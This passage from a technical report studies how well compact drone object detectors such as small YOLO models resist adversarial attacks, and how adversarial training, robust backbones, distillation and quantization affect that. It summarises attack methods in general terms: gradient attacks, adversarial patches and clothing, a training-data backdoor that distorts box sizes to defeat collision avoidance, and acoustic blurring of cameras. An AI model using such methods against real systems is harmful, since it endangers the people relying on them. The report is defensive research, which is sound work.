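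Training takes about twice as long as for a normal SSD. Lébé and colleagues report no overhead at run time, because the finished weights fit into ordinary convolutions. Their explanation leaves out the sorting activations, which stay in the deployed network. They also give no timings on edge hardware.

Size is a bigger obstacle. They give no parameter count, but an SSD with their VGG16 backbone has more than 20 million parameters, well above the compact range. They chose SSD partly because the building blocks of recent YOLO models are harder to constrain, and the constraints rule out starting from ordinary pretrained weights. A second constrained detector, based on FCOS, also became more robust but lost 4.0 points of clean mAP50 on KITTI and 7.7 on LARD. It also uses a VGG backbone, so the method has not yet been tried on a network of the size that small drones carry.

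## Whether small networks can hold robustness

Three compact YOLO detectors lost between 17% and 47% of their clean accuracy after adversarial training. A common explanation for such losses is that small networks lack capacity, the range of functions a network can represent. Capacity generally grows with the number of parameters. If robustness requires high capacity, a detector small enough for a drone will be hard to make robust, however well it is trained.

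Because of their limited capacity, small detectors might be easier to fool than large ones when undefended, and they might also gain less from adversarial training, but either could be true without the other.

### The capacity argument

A classifier divides all possible pictures into regions, one for each label. It is accurate on clean pictures if each one lies in the right region, and robust if every altered version within the perturbation budget lies there too. If the budget limits the change at each pixel, these versions fill a box around the original, which mathematicians call a ball.

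Suppose pictures had only two pixels, so each could be plotted as a point. Two pictures of cars lie at (0, 1) and (10, 1), and a picture of a truck lies at (5, 0). A horizontal line at height 0.5 separates the cars from the truck. With a budget of 0.4, the line still works, because the squares around the cars reach down to 0.6 and the square around the truck reaches up to 0.4. With a budget of 1, no straight line works, because any line with both car squares on one side also has everything between them on that side, including the upper half of the truck's square. The squares do not overlap, so a robust boundary exists, but it has to bend around the truck, which takes more numbers to describe than a straight line.

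Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, illustrate the argument with a similar drawing and conclude that robustness takes much more capacity than clean accuracy does. The argument doesn't establish how much more. In the two-pixel example, a budget of 0.4 needs no extra capacity, so a small network might be robust to small perturbations and fail only at larger ones.

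In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, Nakkiran (2019) proves that for some classification tasks, simple classifiers can be accurate, even on inputs with random noise, but none can be robust. More complex classifiers can be robust on these tasks, but in some cases they must be exponentially more complex. Among the simple classifiers, more robustness also means less clean accuracy, so this trade-off can come from the limits of the classifier rather than the task. That would fit the losses of the compact YOLO detectors. But Nakkiran designed these tasks for the proof, and experiments are needed to determine whether the same holds for photographs.

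### Experiments on classifiers

Mądry and colleagues tested the argument on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Their smallest network had a layer of 2 filters, a layer of 4 filters and a layer of 64 units, for a total of about 13,000 parameters. They repeatedly doubled the layer widths and trained each network on clean images, on single-step attacks and on PGD. The perturbation budget was 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, nearly ten times the usual 8/255.

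After training with PGD, the small networks gave the same answer for every picture, although they could learn to classify clean digits accurately. No attack can change a constant answer, and assigning equal probability to all ten digits gives a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3. If training cannot find a robust solution with a lower loss for a small network, it converges to this constant answer. Wider networks had a lower loss under attack. After four doublings in width, the network had 32 and 64 filters and 1,024 units, and its accuracy was 89.3% under the strongest attack tested.

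That last network has about 3.3 million parameters, roughly as many as YOLOv8 nano. A network of that size can therefore be very robust if the task is easy enough, but reading digits is much easier than finding cars in aerial images. The team also used CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images of ten kinds of object. Even a network ten times wider than the standard one scored only 45.8% on it under PGD with a budget of 8/255. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% after normal training.

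Mądry and colleagues also report that extra width made even normally trained networks more resistant to single-step attacks. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) disputes that this is real robustness. In its experiments, wider networks did better against attacks that follow the gradient but were more vulnerable to the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that causes an error.

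Later studies measured how robustness changes with both network size and training data. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million computer-generated pictures. They fitted a formula for the loss, which for training pictures of perfect quality is:

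loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The other letters are constants the team estimated from the results, and E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data.

According to this formula, the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A network of 79 million parameters, trained with the same compute, scored 71.6% against AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, which was about one percentage point higher. Bartoldson and colleagues also estimate that a network half the most efficient size needs only about 10% more training compute to reach the same loss. The extra training is worthwhile for a drone, because its makers train the network once and the drone then runs it on every frame.

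Extra pictures can make up for a smaller network only up to a point. They shrink the term with D but leave A / N^α unchanged, so a network of a given size cannot get below a certain loss however much data it has. The 10% estimate applies to networks that start at roughly 80 million parameters and is weak evidence about networks shrunk to 3 million. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) reports a similar limit for classifiers with a Lipschitz constant of 1, the kind of constraint used in LipSSD. In these classifiers, the benefit of extra data eventually fades unless the network grows too.

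A small network may also fail to be robust solely because it was trained on too few images. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves, for a simple model of the data, that robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning, regardless of the network. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) finds that extra compute improves adversarial training less than it improves standard training. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 took six years to rise from 44% to 71%, with networks far too large for a drone.

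### Undefended detectors of different sizes

Pham, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors*, attacked all five sizes of YOLOv8, from nano to extra-large. Their attack changes the pixels inside the detected boxes step by step until the detector finds nothing. The number of steps grew roughly in proportion to the size of the model, and the nano model needed the least distortion. For one picture of a bear, the distortion was 0.0004 for the nano model and 0.056 for the extra-large one, where 0 means the altered picture correlates perfectly with the original.

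But the attack succeeded at every model size, reducing the mAP of all five models on COCO from between 25% and 40% to less than 0.1%. The extra steps are not much of an obstacle, since an attacker can compute them in advance on a desktop machine. The scene can affect the number of steps as much as the model does. In the team's examples, an image with separate objects took about 90 steps and one with overlapping objects took 580.

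Model size matters more when the attacker can change the image only by a limited amount. When Pham and colleagues fixed the amount of distortion in advance, the nano model was the easiest to fool and the extra-large model the hardest. Attacks with 10% distortion still succeeded more than 80% of the time. They also tested whether attacks made for one model size worked on the others. The table gives mAP on COCO.

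| Attack made for | Nano | Small | Medium | Large | Extra-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 25.0% | 33.3% | 37.0% | 38.9% | 40.0% |
| YOLOv8 nano | 0.1% | 18.1% | 25.2% | 28.3% | 29.5% |
| YOLOv8 medium | 2.2% | 4.4% | 0.0% | 13.1% | 15.3% |
| YOLOv8 extra-large | 1.4% | 2.9% | 5.5% | 6.5% | 0.1% |

An attack made for the extra-large model nearly disables the nano model, while the reverse attack leaves the extra-large model with about three quarters of its score. Pham and colleagues suggest that large models produce perturbations that generalise better. A simpler explanation is that attacks made for larger models distort the picture more, so they are stronger when used on smaller models. The asymmetry also almost vanished when the team repeated the test on VOC pictures. There, the attack made for the nano model cut the extra-large model's score from 64.0% to 1.3%.

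*Delving into YOLO Object Detection Models* (Apostolidis and Papakostas, 2025) compared more than 40 pretrained models on 5,000 COCO images. The attacker had no access to the models' parameters or gradients. The table shows results for the largest attack budget, 0.1 of the brightness range, or about 26/255. Scores use the stricter version of mAP, and the last column gives the drop in score from the single-step attack as a share of the original score.

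| Detector | Parameters | Before attack | Points lost, single step | Points lost, PGD | Share lost, single step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11 nano | 2.6 million | 36.8% | 12.1 | 8.2 | 33% |
| YOLO11 small | 9.4 million | 43.8% | 10.5 | 7.5 | 24% |
| YOLO11 medium | 20.1 million | 47.7% | 9.0 | 5.9 | 19% |
| YOLO11 large | 25.3 million | 50.0% | 7.9 | 5.4 | 16% |
| YOLO11 extra-large | 56.9 million | 51.6% | 6.5 | 4.0 | 13% |
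| YOLOX small | 9.0 million | 27.1% | 5.6 | 3.8 | 21% |
| YOLOX extra-large | 99.1 million | 35.4% | 4.3 | 2.8 | 12% |

Within the YOLO11 family, larger models lose steadily fewer points under attack. Design also matters, because YOLOX small lost fewer points than a YOLO11 model six times its size. But some of YOLOX's apparent advantage comes from its low starting score. Resizing the images to 640 by 640 pixels had already lowered YOLOX small's score from 40.5% to 27.1% before any attack.

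The attacks in this comparison were very weak. With a budget of 0.03, close to 8/255, no model lost more than 1.5 points. YOLOv4 lost 0.8 points, whereas a YOLOv4 tested on driving scenes lost 55.8 when Choi and Tian attacked it with full access to the network and a budget of 8/255. PGD also did less damage than the single-step attack, although repeated steps should find more damaging perturbations. Its step size was 0.1, as large as the largest budget, so it could not make the small adjustments that normally make it strong. With ordinary random noise, YOLO11 nano lost 10.4 points and the extra-large model lost 6.2, almost as much as with the single-step attack. The table is therefore better evidence that small models tolerate noise poorly than that they are more vulnerable to deliberate attacks.

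Even tolerance of poor images does not always improve with model size. When Apostolidis and Papakostas pixelated the images, YOLO11 nano lost 5.6 points and the extra-large model lost 10.3. Under motion blur, which affects drones more than pixelation does, the nano model lost slightly fewer points (7.8 against 8.8) but a larger share of its score. The researchers suggest that large models depend more on fine detail, which pixelation destroys.

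In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 image classifiers and measured how often an attack changed a correct answer to a wrong one. On average, this attack success rate rose by 13.4 percentage points for every tenfold reduction in parameters, or 12.5 points when they controlled for the amount of training data.

The figure cannot be assumed to apply to compact detectors. The attacks included random colour changes, geometric masks, pasted objects, and corruptions such as blur and noise, but none used gradients. The smallest of the 36 models has 20 million parameters, and only three have fewer than 80 million, so the lower end of the curve is based on few data points. Extending it to the 3.16 million parameters of YOLOv8 nano would give an attack success rate of about 54%, but no model near that size was tested. Zimmerli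 and colleagues list gradient attacks and object detection as future work.

*Dithering Defense* (2026) tested gradient attacks on three sizes of vision transformer. With an attack budget of 3/255 and no defence, the mAP of all three fell below 1.6%. Size mattered only with a defence that reduces each picture to a few brightness levels. Under one attack not adapted to that defence, the smallest network recovered to 72.0% and the largest to 88.9%. None of these is a compact detector, but the YOLOv8 results show the same pattern: an attacker with full access and enough steps can defeat an undefended network of any size.

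Larger models are more vulnerable to some attacks. *ShrinkBox* (2025) tested a backdoor attack, in which the attacker tampers with the training data so that the trained detector makes a chosen error. The attack aims to disrupt collision avoidance in cars by making the detector draw boxes of the wrong size, which would also mislead a drone that estimates distance from box size. Across 60 YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 models, the larger ones were easier to attack and kept their accuracy on clean images. A larger network may have more capacity to learn the attacker's rule alongside the real task.

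### What small detectors gain from adversarial training

The most direct comparison of a small and a large YOLO detector after adversarial training comes from Canady, Zhou and colleagues in *Adversarially Robust Edge-Based Object Detection for Assuredly Autonomous Systems*. They divided the VOC training images into four groups and attacked each with a different aim: to hide objects, mislabel them, add false ones, or cause errors of any kind. They then trained YOLOv3 and YOLOv3-tiny on the clean and attacked images together, with separate versions of the training set for perturbation budgets of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255.

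This kind of training raised YOLOv3's mAP on attacked test images by up to 17 points, but YOLOv3-tiny's by only 1 to 2. Canady and colleagues suggest that the tiny model had too few weights to benefit from the extra data. They also point out that its clean mAP was only 20% to 25%, which left less room for improvement. The low clean mAP explains only part of the difference, because the tiny model also gained less relative to its clean score. Its gain was 4% to 10% of that score, while 17 points is nearly 40% of the full model's clean mAP of about 45%.

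However, Canady and colleagues report training the tiny model for only 100 or 200 iterations and the full one for 50,000. In Darknet, the software they used, an iteration normally means one batch, typically of 64 pictures. At that rate, 200 iterations would cover less than half of the combined training set of roughly 27,000 pictures, while 50,000 would cover it about 120 times. This difference in training could explain the whole result.

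The figures may not mean this. The team writes elsewhere that a detector normally needs more than 100 iterations to reach its best performance, which makes sense only if an iteration is a full pass through the data. If the same holds for the tiny model, it had as much training as the full one. Either way, it had not learned to detect objects well. The YOLOv3-tiny that Wang and colleagues trained normally on VOC scored more than twice as high, and it stayed well ahead even after adversarial training. With a model as weak as Canady's, it is hard to distinguish a lack of capacity from poor training.

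Canady and colleagues also computed all the attacked images in advance instead of attacking the current network for every batch, so the detectors could just learn to ignore a fixed set of perturbations. They list YOLOv3 as the target of the training attacks and mention no separate set for the tiny model, so it probably trained on perturbations made for a different network. The test attacks were also computed in advance, and nobody attacked the hardened detectors directly, so the full model's 17-point gain may overstate its robustness.

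A second version of the method randomly replaced clean images with attacked ones made for three different detectors. The team applied it to Faster R-CNN, a slower detector that first proposes regions and then classifies them. Versions with a small MobileNet backbone also improved under attack, with no loss of clean accuracy. This is weak evidence that size is not the only explanation, because these detectors started from pretrained weights, while the YOLO models in the main comparison started from scratch. The larger MobileNet version also has about 19 million parameters in its standard form, well above the compact range.

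The last test imitated Poltergeist, an attack that directs sound at a camera's motion sensors to make its stabiliser blur the picture. The normally trained and the hardened YOLOv3-tiny both fell to a mAP of 0% on every kind of blur. The full YOLOv3 reached at most 14.3% with normal training and 28.6% with adversarial training. YOLO11 nano lost only 7.8 points to the motion blur that Apostolidis and Papakostas used, so the 0% does not prove that tiny networks cannot cope with blur. The blur levels differed between the two tests, and poor training is again a likely cause of YOLOv3-tiny's failure. A larger backbone also did not always give a better score, as the hardened Faster R-CNN averaged 8.1% with its smallest MobileNet version and 7.7% with a much larger ResNet50.

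The detectors took 50 to 350 milliseconds per image on a Jetson TX2, an older Nvidia module, and 10 to 80 on a desktop machine, with the same accuracy on both. Even the fastest detector on the TX2 exceeded the limit of 33.3 milliseconds per frame, so a drone with this module could not have switched to a larger model to gain robustness.

Other results are more favourable to small networks. Wang and colleagues trained compact YOLO detectors with a budget of 1/255, and the detectors recovered much of the accuracy they had lost to latency attacks. This agrees with the two-pixel example, in which a small budget requires little of the boundary. Zimmerli and colleagues trained a ResNet50 classifier, one of the smallest models in their comparison, on pictures covered with geometric masks. Its accuracy on such pictures was close to human accuracy, while the same network with normal training failed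 even at the faintest setting. The protection did not carry over to masks in new colours.

*Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (2026) compared ResNet50 with the much smaller MobileNet on four classification datasets. Depending on the dataset and attack, MobileNet's lowest accuracy ranged from 3.5% to 90.1%, and ResNet50's from 6.5% to 65.1%. MobileNet was not consistently worse, and accuracy depended far more on the dataset than on the network.

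The number of labels may matter too. According to *Robustness from Simple Classifiers* (2020), classifiers trained on many classes had slightly higher clean accuracy but were less robust on a two-class test than classifiers trained on a simpler set of labels. COCO has 80 classes, and a drone may need only a few. Training on fewer labels might therefore free some of a small network's capacity for robustness, but the 2020 result comes from classifiers and needs testing on detectors.

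### An experiment that would isolate size

Separating the effect of model size from that of architecture requires training several sizes of the same detector. *When Bigger is Worse* (2026) did this with all five YOLO11 models, which share one design and range from 2.6 million to 57.0 million parameters, and also varied the amount of training data and the image resolution. It measured only clean accuracy, and nobody seems to have published the same experiments with adversarial training.

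Such an experiment would train every model size on the same images and labels, from the same starting conditions, and generate new attacks against the current network for each batch. Training would continue until robust accuracy on separate images stopped improving, to remove the effect of training length, and the results would include the whole curve. Perturbation budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 would show where the small models begin to fail. The final tests would have to attack each hardened detector directly, with many PGD steps and newly optimised patches. Repeating the experiment with a second detector family, such as YOLOX, would show whether the results depend on the architecture.

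If the nano model's robust accuracy levelled off well below that of the larger models, and more data did not help, its limited capacity would be the likely cause. If its robust accuracy kept rising, earlier experiments had probably stopped too soon. A university laboratory could run this experiment. Wu and colleagues trained their defence for a small YOLO model on COCO in about 10 hours on one graphics card, although repeated PGD attacks and larger models would multiply that time.

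Even if the results showed a clear plateau, a small network might still be able to represent a robust solution that direct training fails to find. To test this, the experiment could add nano models trained to imitate a large robust detector or made by pruning one. If these were more robust than the nano models trained directly, the limit would be the training method rather than the number of parameters.

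## Passing robustness from a large model to a small one

Two methods can help a small network find a robust solution that it would miss if trained alone. One is to build the detector on a backbone already trained to resist attacks using a much larger set of images, which makes up for a lack of data. The other is robust distillation, in which the detector learns to imitate a larger, robust network.

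### Starting from a robust backbone

Detectors usually start from a backbone trained to classify ImageNet photographs. MTD and the methods that followed it used a backbone trained only on clean images, and introduced attacks when training the whole detector. *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (Li, Chen and Hu, 2023) instead used a ResNet-50 that another team had adversarially trained on ImageNet.

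They first retested the older methods with a stronger attack. Earlier tests had used PGD steps as large as the whole perturbation budget, while theirs used 20 steps, each a quarter of the budget. On VOC with a budget of 8/255, an SSD with MTD scored 19.6% under the attack on the class loss, and one trained on the plain summed loss scored 20.7%, so MTD no longer had an advantage. The detector of Dong, Wei and Lin fell from a reported 41.5% to 0.7%.

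The robust backbone made a larger difference than any of these training methods. The table shows mAP50, and the last two columns give it under the same attack on the class loss.

| Detector | Dataset and budget | Clean, normal training | Clean, ordinary backbone | Clean, robust backbone | Attacked, ordinary backbone | Attacked, robust backbone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | VOC, 8/255 | 80.4% | 58.5% | 69.7% | 19.0% | 32.2% |
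| Faster R-CNN | COCO, 4/255 | 62.2% | 41.2% | 49.3% | 18.6% | 25.5% |
| FCOS | COCO, 4/255 | 60.9% | 35.6% | 46.6% | 17.7% | 25.2% |
| DN-DETR | COCO, 4/255 | 61.9% | 44.8% | 49.1% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

DN-DETR is a transformer-based detector, and the three designs share little besides the backbone. Clean and robust accuracy both rose in every row, which is unusual for a defence, but clean accuracy stayed well below the level reached with normal training.

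Later training can easily destroy the backbone's robustness. When Li and colleagues updated the backbone as fast as the rest of Faster R-CNN, using the same optimiser, the detector scored only 21.2% under attack on VOC. They therefore cut the backbone's learning rate to a tenth. Longer training on the detection data did not make up for starting with an ordinary backbone, since ten times as many rounds brought only a slight gain.

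To save time, they used free adversarial training. A single backward pass gives the gradients for both the image and the parameters, so the program updates both at once and reuses each batch several times. Training took about a tenth as long as with ten PGD steps and gave nearly the same robustness. The robust backbone takes three to four times as long to train as an ordinary one, but many detectors can share it.

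Small objects remained a weak point. On the stricter version of mAP, the three COCO detectors with robust backbones scored 12.5% to 16.4% for small objects on clean images and 5.3% to 6.4% under attack. COCO counts an object as small if it covers an area smaller than 32 by 32 pixels. The car in the earlier example, at roughly 42 by 17 pixels, is already small by this definition when filmed from 60 metres.

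### Training on patches and pixels together

*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of backbone but trained against patches as well as pixel perturbations. For each labelled object, the training program has a 50% chance of placing a square near the centre of the bounding box. It randomises the position so that the detector cannot infer the box's location from the square. The square's side is 28% of the box's diagonal. The program divides the square into 64 smaller ones and keeps the 32 where the loss is most sensitive to pixel changes. Pixels in those smaller squares may change by up to 64/255, and a second perturbation may change every pixel in the image by up to 4/255.

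The main tests measured how well the detectors found people under three attacks. One puts a patch on the person, another covers the clothing with a repeating pattern, and the third covers it with a camouflage print. The attacker had full access to each hardened detector. The table shows average precision at 50% overlap.

| Detector | Training | Patch | Repeating pattern | Camouflage print |
|---|---|---|---|---|
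| Faster R-CNN | Normal | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Faster R-CNN | Pixel attacks | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | PBCAT | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |
| FCOS | Normal | 53.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| FCOS | Pixel attacks | 29.9% | 30.1% | 17.7% |
| FCOS | PBCAT | 58.0% | 55.1% | 26.0% |
| DN-DETR | Normal | 2.4% | 0.3% | 2.8% |
| DN-DETR | Pixel attacks | 23.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| DN-DETR | PBCAT | 56.3% | 16.8% | 56.8% |

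PBCAT gave the best result for every detector and attack, but the gains were uneven. FCOS is the closest of the three detectors to YOLO, since it also predicts boxes on a grid in a single pass. PBCAT improved FCOS's score against patches by only 4.1 points over normal training, and training on pixel attacks alone lowered that score.

Both kinds of perturbation were necessary. A Faster R-CNN trained only on patches scored 35.4% against the patch attack, slightly below the undefended detector, and under 2% against either clothing pattern. Adding the pixel perturbation raised the patch score to 72.8%, and choosing the most sensitive squares raised it to 77.6%. On clean pedestrian images, PBCAT lowered Faster R-CNN's score from 96.2% to 95.4%. That loss is probably small because the test is easy, since robust training reduced the detectors' clean accuracy much more on COCO.

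These were digital tests. PBCAT also tested Faster R-CNN on four videos of people wearing the printed clothing, none of them filmed from the air. The detector found the people in most frames.

Training on eight RTX 3090 GPUs took 44 hours for Faster R-CNN, 38 for FCOS and 48 for DN-DETR. Training on pixel attacks alone took 26 to 34 hours. The team attributes the extra time mainly to choosing the patch locations, which its code does on the CPU.

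### Backbones small enough for a drone

PBCAT excludes YOLO because YOLO backbones are custom designs and no adversarially trained versions were available. It states that adversarial training of a detector needs an adversarially trained backbone to succeed, but its results support a weaker claim. Faster R-CNN trained with MTD on an ordinary backbone scored 54.6% against the patch, close to the 56.1% for pixel training on a robust backbone. Against the repeating pattern, the scores were 1.4% and 30.5%, respectively.

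No robust backbone for a compact YOLO seems to have appeared since. In August 2026, Wu and colleagues still started both their small YOLO and a Faster R-CNN with a MobileNetV3 backbone from ordinary COCO-trained weights. This is only weak evidence that no robust weights were available for mobile networks, because their method generates varied detectors and may not need robust starting weights.

YOLOv8 also comes as an image classifier, and there is no obvious technical obstacle to training it adversarially on ImageNet. The result might be disappointing, though, because a small backbone has the same capacity problem as a small detector. The ResNet-50 that Li and colleagues used has about 23 million parameters and classifies only 36.4% of ImageNet pictures correctly under AutoAttack. A backbone with 2 million parameters would probably do much worse if trained in the same way.

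Robustness also depends on how the parameters are divided between the backbone and the head. Li and colleagues added layers to the backbone of one Faster R-CNN and narrowed its head. This cut the parameters from 45.3 million to 38.5 million and raised mAP50 under attack from 32.4% to 33.3%, at the same speed on a desktop card. A compact detector might benefit from the same change, but they did not build one.

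### Imitating a robust classifier

In distillation, a small network (the student) learns from the output of a large one (the teacher). An ordinary label only identifies the object in a picture, such as a car. The teacher might instead give probabilities of 0.7 for a car and 0.3 for a truck, and these soft labels also show which pictures are ambiguous.

Robust distillation asks the student to give the teacher's answer even when the picture has been attacked:

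loss = α · KL( S(x′), T(x) ) + (1 − α) · clean term

S is the student, T the teacher, x the clean picture and x′ the attacked one. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The weight α sets the balance between robustness and clean accuracy. Training still follows the min-max scheme, with the attacks aimed at the student.

*Adversarially Robust Distillation* (Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues, 2019) introduced this loss, known as ARD. Its clean term compares the student's output on x with the true label, and its attack perturbs x to push the student's output away from that label. *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* (Zi, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) replaced the true label in both places with the teacher's output. In this version, called RSLAD, the clean term is KL( S(x), T(x) ), and the attack searches for the x′ that maximizes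 KL( S(x′), T(x) ).

Both teams used MobileNetV2 as a student. Its CIFAR-10 version has 2.3 million parameters, about as many as YOLO26 nano. In Zi and colleagues' experiments, its accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 46.3% after ordinary adversarial training, 48.3% with ARD and 50.2% with RSLAD, and clean accuracy rose by about a point. The teacher scored 53.1% under AutoAttack, so RSLAD closed more than half the gap. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it closed only about a quarter.

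At least some of the small network's weakness on CIFAR-10 therefore came from the way it was trained. The teacher doesn't have to be larger than the student. When Goldblum and colleagues distilled an adversarially trained ResNet-18 into a fresh copy of the same network, robust accuracy under PGD rose from 44.5% to 51.2%. The same procedure added only one percentage point for MobileNetV2.

The teacher needs to be robust itself, however. With a normally trained teacher, RSLAD gave a ResNet-18 student 42.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, less than the 45.8% it reached through adversarial training without a teacher. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) likewise concludes from earlier work that adversarial training creates the robustness and distillation passes it on.

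Distillation on clean images alone is much faster than ARD but unreliable. It took Goldblum and colleagues about 5 hours on one graphics card, compared with 41 for ARD. MobileNetV2 had 38.2% accuracy under attack when its teacher was a robust ResNet-18, but 5.5% when the teacher was a larger adversarially trained model.

### When a stronger teacher does harm

Zi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 student with six teachers. The student's robustness rose with the size of the teacher until the teacher was about 4.5 times as large as the student, and then fell. They concluded that the largest teachers were too complex for the student to imitate. By that ratio, the best teacher for YOLOv8 nano would be only slightly larger than YOLOv8 small. But the two largest teachers also came from another laboratory that used a different training method, so their size may not explain the drop in robustness.

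Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, blame the teacher's confidence. They trained 60 models of each architecture on CIFAR-10 and counted the training images that none of the 60 could classify robustly. MobileNetV2 had 8,979 such images out of 50,000, and a large WideResNet had 1,559.

Suppose a student under attack gives the correct class of one of these pictures a probability of 0.2. Training pushes that output towards the teacher's probability in proportion to the difference between them. If the teacher's probability is 0.99, the difference is 0.79, and the student gets a large push every time the picture appears. It cannot represent the feature it needs to classify the picture robustly, so it reduces the loss by memorising accidental details of the picture and becomes less robust on new ones. If the teacher's probability is 0.3, the difference is only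 0.1, and the student memorises much less.

Lee and Chung prove that this happens in a simplified two-layer network that cannot represent one of the useful features. They also compared two real teachers across five distillation methods, where one teacher was nearly certain about the difficult pictures and the other was very unsure. The students' robust accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 40.7% with the confident teacher and 50.6% with the unsure one, while clean accuracy differed by less than a point. Both teachers were very large networks, which suggests that a wide gap in size is harmless if the teacher is unsure about the difficult pictures.

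A true label is equivalent to the output of a completely confident teacher, so ordinary adversarial training has the same problem. In aerial images, the hardest examples probably include distant vehicles only a few pixels long. A compact detector adversarially trained to label each of these as a car with full certainty might memorise them in the same way. A less confident teacher could reduce the pressure to memorise them, but these experiments covered only classifiers.

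### What a detector has to imitate

YOLOv8 produces 8,400 candidate boxes rather than a classifier's single list of probabilities, so a distillation loss for detectors first has to pair the student's candidates with the teacher's. Pairing is simple between two sizes of YOLOv8 because they share the same grids, but Faster R-CNN's region proposals do not line up with those grids. The loss then needs a class term for each pair and a box term based on distance or overlap. It also needs an objectness term for detectors with a separate objectness output, such as YOLOv5.

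Many methods also match the feature maps from the backbone or neck. A nano model has fewer channels than its teacher, so training requires an extra layer to convert between them. Most of each map is background. On the finest grid, a car of 42 by 17 pixels covers about a dozen of 6,400 cells, or 0.2%, so it would barely affect a plain average of the mismatch. *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Self-Knowledge Distillation* (Xu, Chu and colleagues, 2021) averages the mismatch separately over objects and background, so small objects keep their weight.

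The method trains the student so that its features on attacked images resemble both its own features on clean images and those of a teacher, which is the same detector trained normally. It raised precision over the best earlier method by 1.6 points on clean images and 0.5 points on attacked ones.

A simpler version from the year before gave clearer gains on YOLOv3. *Using Feature Alignment Can Improve Clean Average Precision and Adversarial Robustness* (Xu, Huang and Pan, 2020) matched only the averaged output of the backbone. On VOC, with three attack steps in training, mAP50 rose from 60.4% to 67.7% on clean pictures and from 20.1% to 24.1% under attack. The attacked score is an average over PGD with 1, 3, 5 and 10 steps, which includes some weak attacks, so a stronger test would probably give lower figures.

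In both experiments the teacher was as large as the student and had not been trained on attacked images. It helped the student keep its clean accuracy but had no robustness to pass on. No published experiment through 2026 seems to distil a large robust detector into a compact one, probably because a suitable teacher is lacking. A large robust YOLO would be easiest to pair with a small one, but it too would benefit from the robust backbone that nobody has released. The FCOS trained with PBCAT could be a substitute, because its three finest grids have the same cell sizes as YOLOv8's.

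Another option is to distil a large robust classifier into a YOLO backbone, then build the detector on top. This would avoid having to pair boxes, and distillation methods for classifiers could be used almost unchanged. The later detection training would still have to preserve the robustness the backbone had learned.

### Which attacks the student learns to resist

A robust teacher does not guarantee that the student will resist the same attacks. In ARD and RSLAD, the teacher processes only clean pictures, and the attacks are computed against the student. If a teacher has learned to resist patches but the student trains only on pixel perturbations, little of the patch resistance might carry over. *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (2026) does use the teacher's output on attacked pictures, and adds a second altered version of each picture,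 chosen to suit the teacher.

Protection against a new attack is hard to predict, even without distillation. In the PBCAT experiments, training on pixel attacks gave Faster R-CNN considerable resistance to printed clothing but gave DN-DETR none. Until someone tests a distilled detector this way, the safer choice for a drone is to include patches in the student's own training, whatever the teacher has learned.

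## What quantization does to robustness

Training stores each of a detector's parameters as a 32-bit floating-point number (FP32). Before deploying the detector on a drone, engineers usually compile it into an inference engine that uses 16-bit floating-point numbers (FP16) or 8-bit integers (INT8), which need less memory and often less time. This reduction in precision, called quantization, slightly changes each quantized layer, so a detector that resisted attacks on the training computer may not resist them on the drone.

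Published results disagree on whether quantization helps or harms robustness. Li, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness*, attribute the disagreement to differences in whether teams train for robustness and at what stage of quantization they do it. Testing with weak attacks is another cause, and probably a more important one.

### Eight-bit arithmetic

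An 8-bit integer can take 256 values, from −128 to 127. To convert a layer's outputs, called activations, the software needs the range they cover, from α to β. It divides this range into 255 equal steps and stores each activation x as an integer q:

S = (β − α) / 255

q = clip( round(x / S) + Z, −128, 127 )

x′ = S · (q − Z)

The scale S is the size of one step, and the zero point Z is the integer that stands for 0. Clipping moves any value outside the range to the nearest end. The last line converts the integer back to x′, which differs from x by the rounding error.

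If activations run from −6 to 6, one step is 12/255, or 0.047, and Z can be 0. An activation of 1.00 is 21.25 steps, so the software stores 21, which represents 0.988. If the activations run only from 0 to 6, the step is half as large and Z is −128, so no integers represent negative activations.

The range of the parameters is known once training ends, but the range of the activations depends on the image. Static quantization therefore needs calibration images, often about a thousand. Engineers run the network on them, record each layer's activations, and use these values to fix S and Z before deployment. If one calibration image drives an activation to 60, a range of −60 to 60 makes every step ten times coarser than a range of −6 to 6 would. Percentile calibration avoids this by ignoring the most extreme values, which the engine then clips. Dynamic quantization measures the range again for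 every image, which takes extra processing time.

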